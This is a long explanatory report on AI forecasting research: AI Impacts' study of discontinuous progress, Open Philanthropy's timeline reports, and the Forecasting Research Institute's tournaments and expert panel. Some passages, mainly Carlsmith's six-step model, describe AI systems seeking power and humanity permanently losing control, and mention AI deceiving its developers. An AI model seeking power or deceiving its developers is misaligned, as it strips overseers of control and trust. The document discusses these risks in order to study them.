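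Some jumps came from steady progress that the records did not show. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, could fly about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it had nowhere near the range to cross the Atlantic. Planes kept getting faster, and when one finally had the range in 1919, the transatlantic speed record reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement all at once. Someone tracking the range and speed of planes could have predicted the jump. AI could produce similar surprises if systems improve steadily at a job but nobody can use them until they reach some level of reliability.

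Many celebrated inventions produced no such jump. For example, the group found none in deaths from syphilis after the arrival of penicillin, or in the energy of particle accelerators. Neither of the two AI trends it studied had one. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labeling contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the contest's trend. But that trend was based on only two years of earlier results, so the finding is weak evidence of how surprising AlexNet was.

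### From old technologies to AI

On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, an AI metric would have roughly a 3 percent chance of such a jump in the next 30 years. This calculation is crude, and some of its errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

The researchers chose cases because they looked abrupt, so AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But nine of the ten events happened in 1858 or later, while some of the trends include thousands of years of slow early progress. A trend in an active modern field could therefore jump more often than the average. AI Impacts also found that about 14 percent of all progress in an average trend came from large, robust jumps, a figure that depends less on those slow early periods.

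The ten-year threshold is a bigger problem for applying the results to AI. With METR's time horizon doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings. To count as even a moderate jump, a new model would have to go from tasks that take a skilled person five hours to tasks that take more than 350 years of full-time work. A model two years ahead of the trend would handle tasks of about 54 hours, which could invalidate a company's safety plans but would not have counted as a jump in the investigation. The smooth record in chess is therefore weak evidence against the leaps that worry people most.

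The number of jumps also depends on the assumed growth curve. Between 1637 and 1876, the largest ships of Britain's Royal Navy made eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement if the expected growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth speeds up so much that the curve reaches infinity at a fixed date, which for these ships was in the late 1860s.

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, shows how much the choice of curve matters. AI Impacts had no long record of civilian ships, so it compared the ship with naval ones. The ship's jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13 when the past trend is treated as a hyperbola. The jump could hardly have been larger on that curve, which implied ships of unlimited size about that many years later. The hyperbola fitted the past data best but failed completely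 as a forecast, since by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

In a separate investigation, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety examined ship sizes and the time needed to travel around the world. He took the idea from AI Impacts' list of promising research projects. Few influential results in AI forecasting have received even this much independent attention.

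The choice of curve also affects the argument about AI. World economic output over the past 10,000 years roughly follows a hyperbola, so the Industrial Revolution can count as part of a long acceleration or as a sudden break. Paul Christiano, AI Impacts' other founder, expects AI to continue the acceleration, with progress that is continuous but extremely fast. He thinks AI powerful enough to double world output in a year will come a few years after AI that can raise it by half.

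### Why some people still expect a jump

People who expect abrupt AI progress answer that ships and explosives are the wrong comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of this argument in 2008, before AI Impacts existed. He argued that human minds drove all past technology and stayed about the same while their tools improved, whereas an AI that can redesign itself would improve the thing doing the research. He expected this process either to die out or to accelerate sharply, because he thought steady growth would require an unlikely balance. He also noted that humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, yet only humans built a technological civilization, which might mean that general intelligence has a threshold.

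Christiano's side accepts much of this. If an AI better than people at every kind of research appeared in today's world, progress would probably become very fast. But they expect weaker systems to come first. Before an AI can speed up research a hundredfold, there should be one that speeds it up twofold, and before that one that helps a little. With many companies competing, somebody will build and sell each of these, so the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the strongest system arrives. The evolutionary evidence is also less direct than it looks, because evolution selected for intelligence only when it helped with survival and reproduction. Engineers who aim at intelligence from the start may not see the same late spurt.

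The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether self-improvement has a threshold, like the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. The historical record can't settle that. Thresholds have sometimes produced enormous jumps, so nobody can dismiss the idea as unprecedented. But most of the trends had no large, robust jump, even though the researchers looked for them, which is a reason to want specific evidence of a threshold in AI.

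The investigation may be more useful for its findings about changes in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for instance, the highest superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. AI Impacts describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should expect faster progress afterward, rather than a return to the old rate from a higher starting point.

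### Other work, and the group in 2026

The jump investigation used many cases to find out how often sudden jumps happened. AI Impacts has also studied single cases in detail to learn how they unfolded. In 2024 its researcher Jeffrey Heninger published a series on the AI Impacts blog about why environmentalism in the United States became so partisan. He traced the political alliances that formed between 1980 and 2008 and concluded that partisanship had not made the movement more popular or effective. He advised other movements to avoid the same path. His warning is plausible for people who campaign on AI safety, but studying one movement in one country isn't enough to determine how much of the outcome was due to partisanship.

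AI Impacts is better known for its surveys of AI researchers, which Grace ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people to the 2023 survey, including a forecast about unsolved mathematics problems that can now be compared with what happened. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

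By late November 2026, AI Impacts had shrunk to Grace and two support staff, and it listed 18 past contributors. It is based at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. As of May 2026, AI Impacts had published one post on its blog since December 2024.

The jump investigation had four main authors, and only Grace remains at AI Impacts. The other three were Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who is now at the AI Futures Project. Their departure matters for anyone who relies on the data, because the researchers expected many small errors. In a January 2023 note on its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), AI Impacts warned of mistakes it had not yet corrected, though it thought the finding of no jumps would probably survive them.

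## Open Philanthropy's own forecasting reports

A foundation deciding where to send its money needs a rough estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. If it is 15 years away, funding for safety research has to start soon, because a research field takes years to build. If it is a century away, most of the money would probably do more good elsewhere. Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015, and the next year its staff estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, as Berger and Oehlsen recount in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Staff later examined the beliefs behind such estimates in long reports that the foundation called worldview investigations.

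The reports give their authors' own conclusions. The foundation has no "institutional view" on AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, and its program staff often disagree. The reports were still influential. When Epoch AI averaged the published timeline models, it gave 78 percent of the weight to models by two Open Philanthropy employees, with 50 percent going to Ajeya Cotra's and 28 percent to Tom Davidson's.

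### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose many copies would together transform the world. She thought a collection of smaller systems might well have this effect first. But training one enormous model is the brute-force approach, so the date it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on the date for other approaches, and its cost is easier to estimate.

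Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated how much computation it would take to match a brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, his core argument is that a brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each carries a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one arithmetic operation. That gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, within a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that AI would be about ten times less efficient, so she used 10¹⁶.

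Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra estimated the training compute with this formula:

Training compute = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much information as a person does in one second. KPᵅ is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra took α to be about 0.8 and put P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, based on the neural networks of 2020.

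H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model learning to handle customer service calls can get useful feedback from almost every word, while one learning to master unfamiliar skills might need months of experience for a single example. With F at 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁴ examples, training takes about 10³² FLOP if the horizon is 30 seconds and about a thousand times more if it is eight hours. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and included short, medium and long versions.

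She also made three estimates from other biological quantities. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the roughly 10⁹ seconds a person takes to grow up performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this "lifetime" figure a thousandfold or more, since engineers' first attempts are usually less efficient than nature. For evolution, she assumed 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her "genome" estimate used the training formula with a long horizon but only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome.

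The table combines Cotra's weights with the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for short and long horizons.)

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute with 2020 methods, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
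| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback in 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgment, but she gave reasons for them. She doubted the lifetime anchor because AI systems need many more examples than people do. She also reasoned that if the amounts of compute already in use were enough, some company would have built a transformative model or at least made a lot of money trying. She therefore ruled out amounts below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and discounted amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30 percent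 of the lifetime anchor's probability.

At the other end, she thought evolution's total computation would very likely be enough. AlphaStar learned to play a complicated game well using less computation than the world's animals performed in an average second of evolution. For the remaining 10 percent, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

### From computation to a date

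Cotra then projected three trends from 2025. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion and double every 2 years, then grow more slowly as it approached a limit of 1 percent of the largest national economy.

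A simplified example shows how such trends produce a date. Suppose that in 2025 a transformative model would need 10³³ FLOP, and that $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap is a factor of 2.5 million, or about 21 doublings. If prices halve every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every 3 years, the number of doublings gained each year is:

1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23

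At 1.23 doublings a year, 21 doublings take about 17 years, so the model becomes affordable in 2042. A model that needed a thousand times more computation would take ten more doublings, or about eight more years at the same pace, and longer once spending reached its limit. Anchors that differ by many orders of magnitude can therefore give dates only a few decades apart.

Cotra used probability distributions for the compute requirement instead of a single number. She estimated about an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

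Her August 2022 revision put the chance of transformative AI at 15 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She revised her forecast mainly because she had changed her mind about what transformative AI would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest of science. AI research also involves a lot of programming, where feedback comes quickly, so short horizons looked more plausible to her.

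### The main objections to the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he thought brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount in one is a poor guide to the amount needed in the other. Astral Codex Ten compares the method to a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts space travel for the year when ships grow as big as the Moon. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover new methods that trends in existing algorithms would not capture, so he expected AI well before 2050.

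Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the model as a way to limit the range of reasonable dates. Cotra similarly thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because unforeseen obstacles could delay a project, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

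The model has held up better against Yudkowsky's objection than its forecast date has. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, progress since 2020 had come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra expected, and no new method had made those measures useless. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the median because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out.

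The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model Cotra had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30 percent a year, because it is a broader and less well-defined goal. Later estimates for leading models were about threefold a year, so even the image-recognition study's rate, about 1.7-fold, would have been too slow. In the simplified example above, threefold progress moves the date from 2042 to 2033.

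Some critics had identified the weakness early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had worked mostly on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, objected that she had used fixed rates for prices and algorithms instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates.

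Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced Cotra's figures with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2022, which moved the median later, to about 2090. Most of the difference came from slower price declines and slower growth in spending, which doubled every 8.4 years in the superforecasters' forecasts. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch's estimates showed that companies had already passed that figure by 2023. The superforecasters have good records, but their spending forecast was a poor reason to prefer 2090.

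### Davidson and Carlsmith

Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" estimated the chance of AGI from how long researchers had been trying to build it and how often ambitious research efforts succeed, without using evidence about brains, chips or the technology itself. Each year of failure slightly lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year. For example, if the chance was 1 in 300 in the first year and 65 years then passed without success, the chance for the next year would be 1 in 365, and the chance over the next 16 years would be about 4 percent.

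Davidson also measured past effort in researchers' time and computing power. Both have grown quickly, so the coming years contain much more effort than the same number of past years, which raises the probability. In Epoch AI's comparison, his model gives 6 percent by 2030, 11 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2100.

The result depends on which past efforts count as comparable, and it ignores what AI systems can already do, which is arguably the best evidence. Davidson left that evidence out deliberately, to get a starting point that could then be adjusted for other evidence. Karnofsky used the report's estimate as a starting point when answering people who thought that any forecast of AGI this century needed extraordinary proof, a demand that is hard to justify if the starting point is already 20 percent by 2100. The argument mattered more in 2021 than it does now, when there is so much direct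 evidence about AI's abilities.

In 2023 Davidson published a model of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. He kept the structure of Cotra's model and added a feedback loop in which AI does some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, and the improved designs produce better AI that can do more of that work. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later updated Davidson's model with Epoch's newer figures for spending, prices, the length of training runs and algorithms, which moved the date to 2030. That agrees with many current forecasts, but it depends on uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress.

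Critics of such feedback loops argue that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers, so a million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Davidson's model partly allows for this, because tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest of the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that limited chips and months-long training runs would slow the loop, but that there are plausible ways around both. For example, better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need. Nobody has yet observed the loop running without human researchers, so the evidence for its speed is indirect.

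Carlsmith forecast the danger from AI instead of its date. He divided the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act at a high level.
2. People have strong incentives to build it.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than attractive systems that do.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do serious damage.
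5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control.
6. This loss of control is a catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied them. Small differences in these estimates change the product a lot. Giving every step 80 percent yields 26 percent for the whole path, but lowering each to 70 percent yields 12 percent. Carlsmith's own answer was far below 50 percent, but he thought it high enough to describe creating agents much more intelligent than people as "playing with fire".

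The usual objection is that multiplying probabilities over a long chain of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. People tend to underestimate how much the probabilities of later steps should rise once they assume the earlier ones happen, and they overlook other paths to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledged the problem and tried versions with fewer steps. The list of steps still helps two people with very different totals see where they disagree.

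### Outside reviewers and a prize contest

Cotra discussed her project with two technical advisors, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano. She then published *Draft report on AI timelines*, asking for comments and warning readers that many of the numbers were still changing. Davidson's 2021 report on economic growth went through a more formal review. He concluded that growth in the richest economies could plausibly reach ten times its usual 2 percent a year by 2100, and he published economists' reviews alongside the report, together with his exchanges with skeptical reviewers.

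Publishing the reviews let readers see the objections, whereas journals usually keep reviews confidential. The foundation chose the reviewers, though, and no independent editor could reject a report or demand changes. Karnofsky judged that the reports had held up under review, but his own organization had produced them.

In March 2023 the foundation invited criticism from anyone by announcing the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 for essays likely to influence its views on either of two questions (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023). The first was the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, with AGI defined roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The second was the probability that, if someone builds AGI by 2070, humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it.

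The contest drew 135 entries, according to Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Six won prizes, two each at $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the authors. Several of them argued against short timelines or high risk:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow looked at interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead within a few decades have less reason to save, so if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term rates should have been higher than they were.
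- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is poor evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead, which was one of Yudkowsky's arguments.
- Alex Bates reworked Carlsmith's calculation with ranges in place of single probabilities. Most combinations then gave a low risk, and a small number of very bad ones raised the average.

The foundation gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Berger and Oehlsen later described this as the contest's top prize and said the paper had strongly challenged the foundation's thinking. The foundation deserves credit for paying for opposing arguments, but a prize shows only that the judges found an essay valuable, not how far they changed their minds.

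### After the change of name

Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program Navigating Transformative AI in October 2025, a few weeks before the foundation itself became Coefficient Giving. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that most of the funding still goes to preventing catastrophes, and that the new name better covers the rest. The old reports remain on the foundation's website, with a warning that some content may be out of date.

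The series of long in-house forecasts seems to have stopped, or at least paused. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is the newest major timelines report on the foundation's list of key writings. Carlsmith's later work on the list is about whether AI systems might deceive their developers and what it would mean to solve that problem. But staff were working on a new timelines analysis in 2025, and Berger and Oehlsen list frameworks for forecasting timelines and takeoff speeds among the kinds of work the foundation considers valuable. The foundation also pays outside groups to forecast.

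## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose 2022 tournament paper won that $75,000 prize, asks many people for forecasts, rewards the good ones, and publishes the results with the forecasters' reasons. It does not build models of AI progress. It also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast. Its two largest studies of opinion about AI are the 2022 tournament and a panel that has answered questions roughly every month since June 2025.

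### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its published results cover 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. The experts had studied AI or other threats to humanity.

Superforecasters and experts first forecast alone, then compared answers in separate teams. Next they moved to mixed teams, and finally they saw another team's forecasts and arguments before making their final forecasts. Each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides.

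The organizers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For later dates, some as far off as 2100, they could not wait for the outcomes before awarding prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored best. The organizers hoped that anyone who could predict a well-informed group's conclusion would have understood the evidence.

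People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but this is a weak reason to trust the low estimates. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12 percent and 3 percent.

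Nearly three months of debate barely narrowed the gap. One superforecaster who took part thought the discussion stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. The organizers spread the discussion across 59 questions, which left little time for the few points that divided people most. Other participants complained of teammates who wrote almost nothing, and of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

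It would be natural to blame the gap on timelines. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. But the survey also asked people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 then rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it must come from beliefs about what happens after AGI. (Only about 20 AI experts answered these questions.)

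In the teams' write-ups, skeptics thought that an AI would find it extremely hard to kill nearly everyone, because some people live on remote islands or in isolated tribes that it would have little reason to hunt down, and because armies would fight back. The worried side pointed to engineered diseases, and expected people to hand AI control of critical systems because it would be much more efficient. Both groups still took the danger seriously, and gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such threats.

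Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is presented. In an experiment, the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. People who answered in odds, next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Presentation may also affect experts, although they have thought more about the question. The tournament's background material listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5 percent.

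### A monthly panel

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and, as a one-time study, couldn't show how opinion changed afterward. The institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys, which the institute calls waves. The panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

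Each wave has five or six questions. An expert earns about $167 per wave, a superforecaster $83 and a member of the public $8, with prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. When the answer is a quantity, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, with a 25 percent chance that the share would be 9 percent or less and a 25 percent chance that it would be more than 28 percent.

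Murphy and colleagues found little sign that economists are as skeptical of AI, or people at AI companies as optimistic, as their reputations suggest. They compared each of the six possible pairs of the four professions on 68 forecasts about the pace of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The small excess means little because many of the comparisons overlap, covering the same question at different dates. The result is good evidence against a large difference between economists and engineers, but with only 68 to 119 people in each profession, the test could easily miss a modest one.

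Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers, which did not differ significantly on 69 percent of the forecasts. Where they did differ, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent. The exception was new medicines, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45 percent of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2040 and experts expected 25 percent. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the forecasts.

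### What the panel forecast in 2026

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about AGI. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals, judged by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is a demanding standard, since one stubborn occupation is enough to delay AGI. (A footnote to the results gives a different definition, based on the top human performance across most such tasks.)

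According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it gives:

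Chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.50 / 0.80), in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but 2050 is several years too early to be the experts' median timeline.

The panel's experts expected AI to reliably complete long software tasks about two decades before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI will succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.

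Wave 8 also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were small for nine months of fast progress, but the gap between the groups narrowed by more than half.

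Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, was again about the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about this smaller kind of disaster, though in 2022 they had been much less worried than the AI experts about catastrophe and extinction.

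For many questions, panelists made separate forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Wave 10, in June and July, applied the same approach to questions about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The table shows median expert forecasts from both waves, with catastrophe defined as in 2022.

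| Outcome | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

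In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, so AI would account for most of the risk. The same experts expected rapid progress to save more than a million lives a year from three diseases. They didn't expect it to raise life satisfaction, which has barely changed in over a decade.

The panel also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released them.

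### When the panel's own opinion decides the answer

Records can establish how much money Americans lose to cybercrime, but not whether AI progress was "rapid" or whether a system deserves to be called AGI. For questions that records can't settle, the institute asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say later, which gives it a definite result to score. It can also get a useful answer from someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that person still earns more by correctly predicting the other panelists' verdict.

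Wave 1 used this method for its broadest question about the pace of AI. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid version, it could outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. The experts' average answer was 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow.

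When the institute released the results on November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress. Two readers on effective altruism's main forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two numbers can be. A panelist who expects some colleagues to misjudge what happened should predict:

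Expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the panelist's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and b is the share that would choose it if progress was not. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance, with a at 80 percent and b at 4 percent. Her answer is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 23 percent. A second expert gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance, with a at 80 percent and b at 20 percent. His answer is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20, which is also 23 percent. The survey records the same answer for both, even though the first expert thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the second does.

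It is also unclear whether panelists did this calculation. The question and its descriptions filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it as asking for a simple probability. Others may have given the single most likely vote share, which would be 4 percent for the first expert above and 20 percent for the second.

The institute accepted the criticism, and by early December it had changed both the report and its public announcement to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose rapid progress. One author said the mistake had little effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. That is fair for most of them. But the 23 percent was the most direct evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. The other evidence was less direct,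 such as a forecast that white-collar jobs would grow by 2 percent by 2030. The correction fixed the wording, but nobody can recover what the panelists meant. The critics suggested first asking each person for their own probability and then adding a scored question about the panel, which would have avoided the problem but made the survey longer.

They also objected to the choice of descriptions, because even the slowest one included household robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. The institute replied that someone who expected less could choose "slow" as the best match. In that case, the 28 percent includes both people who expect the slow description to come true and people who expect much less.

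The AGI question in Wave 8 asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the 80 percent is a probability, not a share. It is still a forecast of opinion, and if panelists raise their standards as AI improves, majority agreement could come years after a system meets the written definition. A vote in 2050 would also need a panel to hold it, and the institute has so far committed to three years of surveys.

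### Who agrees to take part

To find its experts, the institute compiled lists of about 4,000 people, including highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, and staff at AI companies and policy institutes. Most never joined, and those who did were not representative of the institute's target group. About 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of the target group, though the institute counted anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18 percent of the target group but 8 percent of the respondents.

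Murphy and colleagues corrected for this as pollsters do, by giving some people's answers more weight. In the simplest case, the weight is a group's share of the target divided by its share of the sample. Each person with ties to effective altruism would count as 14/28, or half a person, and each employee of a top company as 18/8, or 2.25 people. The actual method adjusts for age, education and several other traits together. The weighting barely changed the results, which suggests that the overrepresentation of effective altruists did not drive them.

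But weighting can only correct for traits that the institute measured. Fewer than 30 people represent everyone who works at the top companies, and if those who agreed to fill in a monthly survey think differently from their colleagues, counting them more than twice makes the error worse. The number of experts who completed the survey also fell by 23 percent between the first wave and the second, then by only 4 percent between the second and the third.

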